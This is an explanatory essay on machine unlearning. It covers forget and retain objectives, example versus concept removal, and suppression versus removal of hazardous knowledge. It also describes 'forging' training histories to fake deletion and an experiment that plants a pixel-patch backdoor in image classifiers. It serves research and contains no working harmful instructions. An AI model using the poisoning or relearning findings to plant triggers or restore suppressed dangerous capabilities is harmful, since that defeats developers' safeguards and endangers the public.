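# Defining what a machine-learning model should forget

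## What a forgetting method has to be told

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it loses particular information or behaviour and keeps the rest. A company might want this because a customer has asked it to erase her data, a publisher objects to the model reciting its novels, or the model explains laboratory techniques that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers have proposed many methods, all of which start from a statement of what to remove, in a form that an algorithm can use. Writing that statement is a large part of the difficulty.

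### Why a model has no entry to delete

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To train it, the developer starts with arbitrary weights and feeds in an enormous collection of text. At each step, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the text that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For language models it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true continuation, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. After training, the developer keeps the weights, and the model runs without the text.

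*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with deleting information from a database. A firm that must delete Susan's phone number from its customer records finds the entry and removes it. If a model was trained on a sentence containing her number, training turned that sentence into small adjustments across weights that also serve many other sentences, and there is no clean way to isolate the part that holds the number. The model may also produce information that no training sentence contained. In the paper's example, one sentence says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer from the two that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which never had an entry that could be removed.

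The training collection itself does behave like a database. A developer can delete Susan's sentence and train a new model on the rest, which gives "forgotten" a precise meaning wherever someone can list the data. Retraining a large model is often too expensive. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a cheaper method called SISA, in which the developer splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a sentence then requires retraining only the model whose part contained it. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and most of today's large models are trained in a single undivided run. Work on language models has therefore concentrated on changing the weights of the finished model.

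### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied "decremental learning" in a simpler kind of model more than two decades ago. Cao and Yang coined "unlearning" in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Much of the early interest in unlearning was legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, but Cooper and colleagues describe that reading as still under debate.

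*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) formalises forgetting requests as a stream of instructions of the form "delete point x_j". The ideal response to each is to retrain the model on the remaining data. Each instruction specifies a record, and nobody has to decide whether anything is wrong with that record.

From about 2023, researchers increasingly used the same word for other tasks. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter, whether it had learned about it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Yao and colleagues (2023) worked on removing harmful answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, addressed knowledge that could help in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for that knowledge and a method for lowering a model's score on them. Ken Liu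 sorts the motives into access revocation, where someone withdraws data, and model correction, where the developer dislikes something the model has learned.

A deletion request includes a list of what the model should forget, but if the request is to forget "dangerous biology", someone has to write that list.

### The usual objective

Most methods that retrain the weights of a language model for this purpose minimise some version of one sum:

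L_forget(D_f; θ) + λ · L_retain(D_r; θ)

- θ stands for all the model's weights, which the algorithm is free to change.
- D_f is the forget set, the examples that show what the model should lose. Each is typically a prompt x with a response y.
- D_r is the retain set, the examples that show what the model should keep.
- L_forget is a number that falls as the model comes to treat the forget examples in the intended way.
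- L_retain is a number that stays low as long as the model handles the retain examples well. Often it is the ordinary training loss. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) instead uses the distance between the new model's predictions and the original's.
- λ, zero or greater, is the exchange rate between the two. A high λ protects the retain set at the expense of forgetting.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) writes the forget term as the average of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) over the forget set, where ℓ is the prediction loss and y_f is an additional input, the response the developer wants instead of the old one. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, a March 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, still gives this as the common formulation, with a minus sign in front of the forget loss. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) notes that leading methods differ in their choice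 of forget loss and of λ.

The forget set can come from outside the training data. Liu and colleagues list several sources: passages from the training collection, passages extracted from the model, collected pairs of harmful prompts and answers, and synthetic text written to illustrate a concept. In the last two cases, the developer may not know whether the model was trained on the examples.

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for L_forget. It reverses training, changing the weights to make the forget text less and less probable. The log-probability it lowers has no lower bound, and the reversed updates also disturb knowledge unrelated to the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent brought two models close to random guessing on the hazardous questions but also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

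Preference-style losses borrow from a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats each forget example as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answer. The paper proposes this as a replacement for gradient ascent that avoids its collapse. Other versions use "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

Representation misdirection (RMU), which later papers credit to Li and colleagues, works on the model's internal representations of text. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, which is its representation of the text. RMU pushes the representation of forget examples at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector c·u, where u sets the direction and c the size, and keeps the representation of retain examples close to the original model's, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*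 (2025) describes.

Some methods don't use the sum. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes task vectors, a method in which a developer trains a copy of the model to be better at the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Here too, the developer specifies the target through examples.

### Where the judgement comes in

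None of these formulas has a symbol for "undesirable". If an engineer swaps the two sets by mistake, with an encyclopaedia as the forget set and papers on virus engineering as the retain set, the code still runs. It trains the model to forget the encyclopaedia and retain the virus engineering. The learning rate and the number of steps affect how far the weights move, but any judgement about what is harmful or worth keeping has to be expressed through the forget set, the retain set, λ and the replacement output. People choose all four, often for convenience.

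The choice of retain set can matter a great deal. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses papers and documents on hazardous topics as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. This pairing does little to protect legitimate virology, because general encyclopaedia text contains little of it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests methods under this arrangement and under a harder one, in which the retain text comes from the same field as the forget text. In the harder case the two sets share much of their vocabulary. Earlier analyses that the paper cites put the overlap in single words at 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. The forgetting and retention terms of the objective then pull the same parts of the model in opposite directions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language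 Models* (2024) treats such closely related material as a standard part of the retain set, alongside general knowledge, but someone still has to decide which related material to protect.

The same experiments on feature-selective misdirection give the retain loss a weight of 1,200. This weight sets the trade-off between forgetting and damage to the retain set. Because the retain and forget losses are on different scales, readers can infer almost nothing from the weight alone about how much biology the model was meant to keep.

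Someone has to choose what the model should output in place of the forgotten material, because a language model always produces some answer, whereas a deleted database entry leaves a blank. Eldan and Russinovich replaced distinctive Harry Potter terms with generic inventions, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Liu and colleagues object that such substitutes make it harder to distinguish a legitimate answer from a hallucination, a confident falsehood. They also warn that a model taught to answer "I don't know" may start to do so on subjects outside the target. Gradient ascent specifies no replacement and leaves the new answer to chance. Ken Liu asks how a model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician, and allows that the practitioner may have to decide.

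### Removal and suppression

A developer also has to decide whether to remove the information from the model's weights or only suppress it, so that the model no longer outputs it even though the weights still hold it. Cooper and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and argue that these methods have more in common with ordinary techniques for shaping a model's behaviour than with removal.

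Output filters and prompting both leave the model itself unchanged. An output filter is a separate program that blocks certain answers. With prompting, a developer can instruct a capable model to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter. This is the only approach here that lets the developer specify the target in a plain English sentence. The model's existing understanding of the subject then determines what the target includes. Ken Liu points out that to make a model avoid an obscure person's home address, the developer would have to write the address into the instructions.

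Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, is harder to classify because the weights do change. A low L_forget shows that the model now responds to the forget examples as intended, but a model can reach that value either by losing the information or by learning not to output it. Barez and colleagues judge that methods based on fine-tuning or simple parameter changes typically mask capabilities. They cite work in which a little further training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated text, brought the knowledge back. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of listed data and use other names, such as suppression, editing and refusal, for the rest.

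Removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model won't output it, either. Cooper and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, and that a user can supply missing information in the prompt. A person exercising a right to erasure presumably wants removal. Good suppression may be enough for a hazardous recipe if the public can use the model only through a company's website, but probably not if anyone can download the weights.

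### "Forget how to make explosives"

Suppose that a company's policy team sends this one line to an engineer. It sounds clear, and most people would agree with its purpose. Barez and colleagues expect targets of this sort to need several rounds of correction, as developers discover new ways for the harmful capability to show itself. Even for a first attempt the engineer needs answers to questions that the line leaves open:

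- Which texts belong in the forget set? Yoon and colleagues ask of bomb-making whether a system should block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. Mining manuals and accounts of fireworks lie somewhere between.
- Which nearby texts belong in the retain set? Fertiliser safety and bomb disposal share much of their vocabulary with the target, and the objective gives them no direct protection if the engineer leaves them out.
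- Is it enough that the model cannot recite a procedure, or must it also be unable to work one out from the chemistry it keeps?
- How much general chemistry is the company willing to lose?
- What should the model answer instead? A refusal admits that there is something to hide, and an invented recipe could injure whoever tries it.
- Must the knowledge leave the weights, or is it enough that users never see it?
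- Does the answer depend on who is asking? Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved professionals the original, which makes "undesirable" partly a fact about the user.
- How will anyone check the result, when a thorough test would need a collection of working instructions that the company has good reason never to assemble?

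## Forgetting listed examples and forgetting what they are examples of

Suppose the engineer who must make a model forget how to make explosives starts with three forum posts, each explaining how to build a bomb at home. She can use them to ask for two different results. In example removal, she wants the model the company would have if it had left those three posts out of training. In concept removal, she wants a model that has lost everything the posts are examples of, including what it learned from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first "untraining" and the second "unlearning", and complain that researchers use "unlearning" for both.

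If the training data contained a thousand similar posts, example removal would leave the model almost unchanged. Someone who wanted a harmless model would call that a failure, although the method would have met its definition.

### Example removal

Researchers judge example removal against the retrained reference, the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. This isn't one particular model. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. The usual definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues (2021), therefore compares how often two procedures would produce each kind of model over many runs. It uses these symbols:

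- D is the training data, and S is the forget set, which is part of D.
- A is the training algorithm. A(D) is the original model, and A(D∖S) is a model retrained on everything except S.
- U is the forgetting method. It takes the original model, S and D, and returns a changed model, U(A(D), S, D).
- R is any collection of possible models.

The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every choice of D, S and R,

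Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

For any property, the forgetting method must produce models with that property about as often as retraining does. The factor e^ε allows a proportional difference, and δ allows a small absolute one. If both are zero, the two procedures produce the same distribution of models.

For instance, let R be the set of models that give Susan's phone number when asked. Suppose that 2% of retrained models would do so, perhaps by guessing from other numbers in her area. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the forgetting method may produce such models in between about 1.7% and 2.3% of runs. The definition rules out forgetting too much as well as too little, so a method whose models never gave the number, perhaps because they refused every question about Susan, would break the first inequality.

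Very few methods for neural networks come with a proof of this kind. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ε and δ that approximate methods achieve are generally unknown. Researchers instead retrain a few models and compare their accuracy with that of the changed model.

### When perfect removal changes nothing

A retrained model may still get the forget examples right, because it can learn the same thing from other data. Example removal takes away only what the model gained from training on the forget set itself. Feldman (2020) proposed a way to measure this gain for a single example i, with input x_i and label y_i:

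mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i when f is trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i when f is trained on D without example i]

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this memorisation score with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". If 95 of 100 image classifiers trained with the photograph output "chair" for it, and only one of 100 trained without it does, the score is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The models could only have learned that label from this example. For an ordinary tabby labelled "cat", the figures might be 99 and 98, and the score 0.01. Models can learn to recognise the tabby from thousands of other cat photographs, so even if a company removes its photograph perfectly, the model will still recognise it just as well.

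An example can also affect predictions on other examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues, following Kulynych and colleagues (2025), call cross-influence. If the forget set has little influence on itself or other examples, perfect removal changes little. If it influences mainly itself, removal mainly makes the model worse at those examples. If it also influences other examples, the model gets worse at those too, and this loss is part of correct removal.

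The score describes one example at a time, so it can mislead when the forget set has several. Suppose Susan's number appears on three web pages. Deleting any one page would barely change how often a model produces the number, so each page scores close to zero, but deleting all three might make the number disappear. Triantafillou and colleagues say that a forget set of non-memorised examples requires no change to the model, but this doesn't follow if the set contains every copy of something. They do make a related point about differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Removing one record from such a model requires no work, but the guarantee weakens as more records are removed. In its simplest form, a bound of ε for one record becomes kε for k records.

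Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the images whose influence is hardest to erase from a classifier. Even models retrained from scratch classified more of the removed images correctly when those images were the hardest to erase than when they were chosen at random. Their accuracy on other images did not suffer. Anyone who judged retraining by whether the model failed on the removed images would have concluded that it had barely worked.

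For most of the algorithms that Zhao and colleagues tested on image classifiers, removal was easier when the forget set contained examples the model had barely memorised, because the original model already resembled a model retrained without them. Removal was harder when the model represented the forget and retain sets in similar ways. In that case, methods that train the model to mislabel each forget image did especially badly, probably because the wrong labels spread to similar images in the retain set.

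Removing listed examples is a reasonable way to handle many privacy requests, because a model has to memorise an unusual fact about one person, found on one page, to reproduce it. Dangerous knowledge is often in many textbooks and papers, so removing a few of them would do very little to make a model forget it.

### Showing that the data were not used

A customer who asks a company to delete her data cannot confirm from the model's new weights that it has done so. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Even if the new weights match those of a model trained without her data, they could also have come from training with it.

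Thudi and colleagues start from a single training step, which averages the weight changes computed from a small batch of examples. Many different batches have nearly the same average. If one batch contained the customer's record, the company can search its other data for a batch that would have produced almost the same step without her. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. By replacing every batch that included her record, the company obtains a coherent training history that leads to the same final weights without it. If the definition of forgetting refers only to weights, the original model already satisfies it and the company need not change anything.

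The paper compares this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one asks for hers back, the builder can give her a spare that came from the other friend, without changing the castle. In this analogy, forging is like painting other people's bricks to match hers.

A complete training log doesn't solve the problem. If the company gives an auditor every intermediate version of the weights and the batch it claims to have used at each step, she can repeat each step and check that the result matches the log. But she has to allow a small error because computers round numbers slightly differently, and the forged batches can pass within that error. Thudi and colleagues produced such forgeries for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and they suggest verifiable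 computation, which lets an outsider check that someone ran a given program.

This objection applies only partly to the (ε, δ) definition, which already compares procedures rather than two sets of weights. But the customer still could not tell whether the definition was met by testing the one model the company shows her, so she would have to trust the company or an auditor who had watched the process.

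### When the model and the forget set are not enough

An honest company can run into trouble for the same reason. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent. The company may prefer such a method because it no longer has the rest of the data, or because processing that data again would cost too much.

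One example is a simple learner that labels numbers as negative or positive. It assumes that every number from some point upwards is positive, and it stores only the smallest positive example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the same model, "3". If someone asks to delete the example at 3, the correct new model is "4" for the first dataset and "8" for the second. The forgetting method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't give the right answer for both.

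The paper extends this to many datasets. If N datasets lead to the same model but require N clearly different models after the same deletion, the method has to divide its outputs among N targets. If the method must also leave models nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, then ε, in a closely related version of the definition above, therefore cannot be much smaller than log N. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, Radić and colleagues show that no finite ε holds for every dataset and request.

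A model could avoid the difficulty by storing more information about its data. The simple learner above normally stores log(N/n) bits about its dataset, where N is now the number of possible positions and n the number of examples. To handle any request to delete up to m examples almost exactly, it needs about m times as much. With 1,024 possible positions per example, ordinary learning stores 10 bits, while handling up to 100 deletions takes about 1,000. This is awkward when the purpose of deletion is privacy, because the model has to memorise more people's data to handle the requests.

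These are worst-case results about small, classical learners. They don't rule out success on a particular request, and a company that keeps its training data can avoid the problem. Radić and colleagues leave open whether large models, which already memorise a good deal, store the right information in a form that a forgetting method could use.

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) identified the order of training as a related obstacle. Developers usually train a language model in stages, for instance on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing unsafe requests. Retrain equivalence means that the changed model makes nearly the same predictions as the retrained reference. Yu and colleagues ask whether "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, can achieve it without knowing the order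 of the stages.

Suppose two linear regression models are trained in two stages, one on A then B and the other on B then A. Gradient ascent on the forget set eventually drives their predictions further and further apart, so the models can't both stay close to a single reference. For example, take a single weight w that predicts a forget example whose true value is y. The loss is (w − y)², and a step of gradient ascent adds 2η(w − y) to w, where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, the distance from y grows by 10% at every step. If the two training orders left the weights 0.1 apart, that gap also grows by 10% a step and is about 11.7 after 50 steps. In the general theorem, the squared difference between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set and the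 step size.

The long-run conclusion would still hold if each model had its own reference, retrained in the same order as the original, because the two references would stay a fixed distance apart while the models diverged. But developers avoid running gradient ascent for long because it wrecks the model, so the early steps matter more in practice.

Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained each one on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last. They then used gradient ascent and two versions of negative preference optimisation to make the models forget the refusals. (Nobody would want this in a real product, but it serves to test the method.)

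The outcome depended heavily on the order. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. Forgetting was slowest in the last position in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the largest Llama and Qwen models, the effect on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

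The experiments compared the models with one another rather than with retrained references, so they are weaker evidence against the view that each training order can have its own reference. But they do show that the same method applied to the same forget set can give different results. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set's gradients, it needs no knowledge of the training history, and it matches retraining. Their result doesn't cover methods that also use retained data or methods that prepare for deletion during training.

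### Concept removal

All these difficulties arise when the company knows exactly which examples it wants to undo. In concept removal, it also has to work out which other examples belong with them. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition:

- B is a behaviour or concept.
- S^full is the complete set of examples in the training data D that capture B.
- S, the forget set, contains some representative examples from S^full.
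- The method U succeeds if U(A(D), S, D) is statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖S^full), a model retrained without any example of B.

The reference in example removal is A(D∖S). Here it is A(D∖S^full), but the method still receives only S as its description of what to remove. If S includes every example of B, the two tasks are the same. Otherwise the method has to generalise from S to the other examples of B, much as ordinary learning generalises from training data.

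A few examples always fit more than one concept. Triantafillou and colleagues write that S "doesn't uniquely specify" B when it is only part of S^full. In their illustration, the forget set contains two circles and a star, and they take the concept to be "being a circle or a star". Someone who saw only those three shapes could as easily conclude that the concept was shapes in general.

The engineer's three forum posts have the same problem. Suppose the training data also contains 40 other guides to home-made bombs, 60 quarry manuals on preparing blasting charges and 90 guides to home-made guns. At least three concepts fit her forget set:

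| Documents | Making bombs at home | Making any explosive | Making any weapon at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 forum posts (the forget set S) | included | included | included |
| 40 other guides to home-made bombs | included | included | included |
| 60 quarry manuals | kept | included | kept |
| 90 guides to home-made guns | kept | kept | included |
| Size of S^full | 43 | 103 | 133 |

Users would notice the differences between the corresponding retrained references. If the concept is making any explosive, the retrained model can't help a quarry engineer but can still explain how to build a gun. If the concept is making any weapon at home, the model can help the engineer but can't explain how to build the gun. The forgetting method receives the same model, forget set and training data in all three cases, so it can't match all three references, just as the simple learner's forgetting method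 couldn't return both 4 and 8. Only someone who knows what the company wants can say which reference is correct.

More examples help narrow down the concept. Adding a quarry manual to the forget set rules out the two narrower readings about things made at home, and adding one to the retain set instead rules out "any explosive". But the engineer can't use everything outside S as her retain set, because that includes the 40 other bomb guides she wants the model to forget. She has to choose the retain examples herself, and each one clarifies only a boundary she has thought of. Her forum posts may also share a language, a writing style or an author, and any of these could be the concept, given only the data.

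The engineer's posts may never have been in a large language model's training data, and Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the definition could allow for this. They also restrict the definition to concepts for which S^full makes sense, which excludes very general capabilities.

A forgetting method will generalise in some way even if nobody has defined the concept to be forgotten. Triantafillou and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a model made to forget the steps for theft might also lose the steps for making a bomb, possibly because the model treats harmful answers as related. They also cite a contrasting result from Li and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to forget with gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation stopped producing the exact answers in the forget set but still produced paraphrases of them.

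In another experiment, Yu and colleagues paired each of 40 unsafe prompts with two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three kinds of answer in six different orders, then used gradient ascent against one of the harmful wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the six cases, while both became less likely in the other two. The forget set was the same throughout, so whether the model lost a particular wording or something closer to the underlying content depended on its training history.

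### Finding only some of the bad data

Corrupted data provides a cleaner test of concept removal, because each example either is corrupted or isn't, even if the developer can't tell which. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) considers a developer who learns that someone has tampered with the training data but has found only some of the affected examples, S, out of the full set, S^full. Since the researchers did the tampering themselves, they could check how well each method dealt with the affected examples it was not given.

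They tampered with the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small patch of white pixels to some training images and relabelled them all as one class, so the model learned to output that class whenever an image contained the patch. In the confusion test, they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the affected images and measured accuracy on the kinds of image where the tampering had reduced it.

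Retraining without the found images, the ideal for example removal, did not help against poisoning until the developer had found more than 80% of the poisoned images. Only 1% of the training images, 500 in the main test, were poisoned. With 400 of them found, the model still learned to respond to the patch from the remaining 100. Methods designed to imitate retraining had the same weakness. In the confusion test, retraining improved accuracy steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining on everything outside the forget set is no longer the right standard when that data contains more of what the model should forget.

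The method selective synaptic dampening removed the poisoning when given only 10% of the affected images. It shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. This also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on a ten-class dataset and 3 on a hundred-class one. The method failed completely in the confusion test, probably because the swapped labels affected many weights fairly evenly, whereas in the poisoning test a few weights mattered up to about 800 times as much to the poisoned images as to the others. Whether the method could generalise from a few examples therefore depended on how the model had stored the corruption, which the developer would not know in advance.

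In these tests, Goel and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the found images were a random sample of all the affected ones. A developer could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the training data, but examples that someone happened to come across would be less representative. Even a random sample may contain too little information to find the rest if it is small and the corruption is subtle, and more computing power would not help.

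More recent work has not removed the difficulty. Triantafillou and colleagues credit Schoepf and colleagues (2025) with beginning to study how the regularity of a corruption affects a method's ability to generalise. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still reports that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data, and cites Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) for failures under adversarial corruption and large-scale poisoning. Goel and colleagues' experiments used image classifiers, so the 80% figure may not carry over to language models. Their target was also much more clearly defined than "dangerous biology", since nobody could disagree about whether an image had the white patch.

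### Describing the target as a distribution

Another approach is to describe a whole population of data instead of listing its members. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) starts with a distribution p₁ to forget, such as toxic comments, and a distribution p₂ to preserve, such as ordinary conversation. The developer edits the training data so that its new distribution p satisfies two conditions:

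KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α (removal)

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε (preservation)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p describes data drawn from another distribution, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. The edited data should therefore be a poor description of what the developer wants to forget but a good description of what she wants to keep.

Suppose that p₁ and p₂ never overlap and that toxic comments make up 10% of the data. The removal figure is log(1/0.10), or about 2.3. Deleting about 91% of the toxic comments cuts their share to 1% and raises the removal figure to about 4.6, while the preservation figure falls to log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. So the developer can meet a demanding target without finding every toxic comment.

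If the two populations overlap, the conditions conflict. If p₁ and p₂ are the same, no edit can achieve an α greater than ε. This definition improves on one that mentions only the forget set, because the developer has to say what she is protecting and can see when her two requests are incompatible. But somebody still has to supply p₁ and p₂, in practice by collecting samples of each, and a sample of toxic comments can come from many different populations. The conditions also apply to the data, so the developer must still train a new model or find a way to change the old one.

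### Which task deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "unlearning" for deleting listed data, because that data determines both the target and the standard of success. A request to forget harmful behaviour depends instead on somebody's policy about what the model should stop doing, and another company could reasonably choose a different policy. Yoon and colleagues worry that using the same term for both lets researchers promise deletion but show only that the model no longer answers certain questions.

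Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by someone else's model. The company's model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to unlearn those solutions, it could train the model not to reproduce them while keeping the improvement. This fails the strict definition unless a model retrained without the solutions would be just as good at mathematics. Yoon and colleagues accept that the definition may require a company to give up a useful skill.

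The most practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models, so researchers will almost never make the comparison the strict definition requires. Yoon and colleagues answer that an aim can be clear even when it is hard to achieve. Researchers can compare with a stated substitute, such as a version of the model saved before the disputed data was added, or retrain a smaller model. If they have no reasonable substitute, they should make a weaker claim. This answer works better for data added late in training than for data scattered through the original collection, where no earlier version of the model is free of it.

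Others doubt that the retrained model is what people want. It might still produce a person's address because another website listed it, or invent an address because it had lost the real one. Yoon and colleagues agree that both can happen, but reply that the definition covers only the influence of particular data, not whether the model gives an address or whether that address is correct. They also accept that keeping information from users is often enough for a product. They see this as a good reason to pursue that goal under its own name, especially since further training can bring suppressed information back.

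It would be simpler to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualified term comes with a definite guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied and ask whether "data unlearning" would describe a method's input or its result. When a developer gives a method individual data points, the model may not change, may lose only those points, or may lose a whole concept.

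The two groups draw similar distinctions, but Yoon and colleagues use the disputed word for forgetting listed data, while Triantafillou and colleagues use it for forgetting concepts. Neither proposal seems likely to settle the usage soon, so a reader of any paper on the subject has to check which result its authors were trying to match.

The two definitions differ less in substance than in vocabulary. Concept removal, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, also uses a retrained model as its reference. Once somebody has listed every document in S^full, removing the concept is the same as removing listed data, and would meet the stricter definition as well. The policy judgement lies in drawing up that list. This approach suits a poisoned dataset, where the developer wants the model she would have had without the poison. It suits the company with the explosives problem less well, because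 even a model retrained without any bomb-making guides might work out a procedure from the chemistry it had kept, and matching that reference would hardly satisfy the company.

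## Knowledge as a target: facts and what follows from them

A recipe that a model infers from its remaining knowledge of chemistry may not appear in any document the company could have listed. If the company wants to remove that recipe too, its target is a piece of knowledge, and someone has to specify which sentences express that knowledge and which are only related to it. This is hard even for a single fact about one person.

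### Observed, latent and higher-order information

Cooper and colleagues divide what a developer might want a model to forget into observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts.

Observed information is data the model saw during training. It can be a whole example ("Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567"), every example that mentions Susan, or only the digits. Latent information appears in no training example, but someone can derive it or draw it out of the trained model. Carlos's trip to Philadelphia is latent because it follows from where Susan's party is and which city she lives in. Higher-order concepts combine observed and latent information into complex, coherent knowledge or skill. The paper's examples include Spiderman, Marie Curie, basketball, justice, Cubism and gravity.

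The same sentence can be observed information for one model and latent information for another. If Carlos announces his trip online and a company trains a model on the announcement, the trip is observed information for that model, but a competitor's model may have to infer it. Latent information can also be wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that Carlos might join the party by video call, in which case a request to forget his whereabouts would apply to a false inference.

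Cooper and colleagues decline to say where latent information becomes a higher-order concept, and they call their definition "somewhat arbitrary." They keep the category because people do propose such concepts as targets. An engineer could expand the target from Susan's address to her daily routine, and then to everything about Susan, without crossing any boundary the definitions set.

### Rewordings

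The narrowest target is a single sentence. But a model can express the same fact in many sentences, and making one of them less likely makes others more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works through a simplified case. Let p_t be the probability of the word to forget and p_s the probability of its nearest synonym. Suppose that training pushes down the target word and leaves the relative odds of all the other words alone. Once the target's probability is close to zero, the synonym's new probability is

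p_s′ = p_s / (1 − p_t)

A model might complete "Susan works as a" with "doctor" 60% of the time and "physician" 30% of the time. If training removes "doctor" and leaves the odds among the other words unchanged, the model answers "physician" 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the time, and its users learn as much as before. This requires the synonym to have been likely already. If "doctor" had 98% and "physician" 0.1%, "physician" would rise only to 5%, and most of the freed probability would go to unrelated words. In real training, the odds among the remaining words would also change, because many words share the weights being updated.

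Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, studied the same movement of probability in whole answers and called it the squeezing effect. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. One question is which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After negative preference optimisation, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20. Anyone who looked only at those two figures would have wrongly concluded that the model had forgotten which language she writes in.

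To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second language model judged the most probable answers to be closest in meaning to the forgotten ones. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation both began by making those answers more likely. Gradient ascent then wrecked the model, which answered one question by repeating the word "always". With negative preference optimisation, the rewordings stayed probable, and the answers remained considerably closer to the originals than those of a model retrained without the data. That comparison matters because a retrained model might also guess "English".

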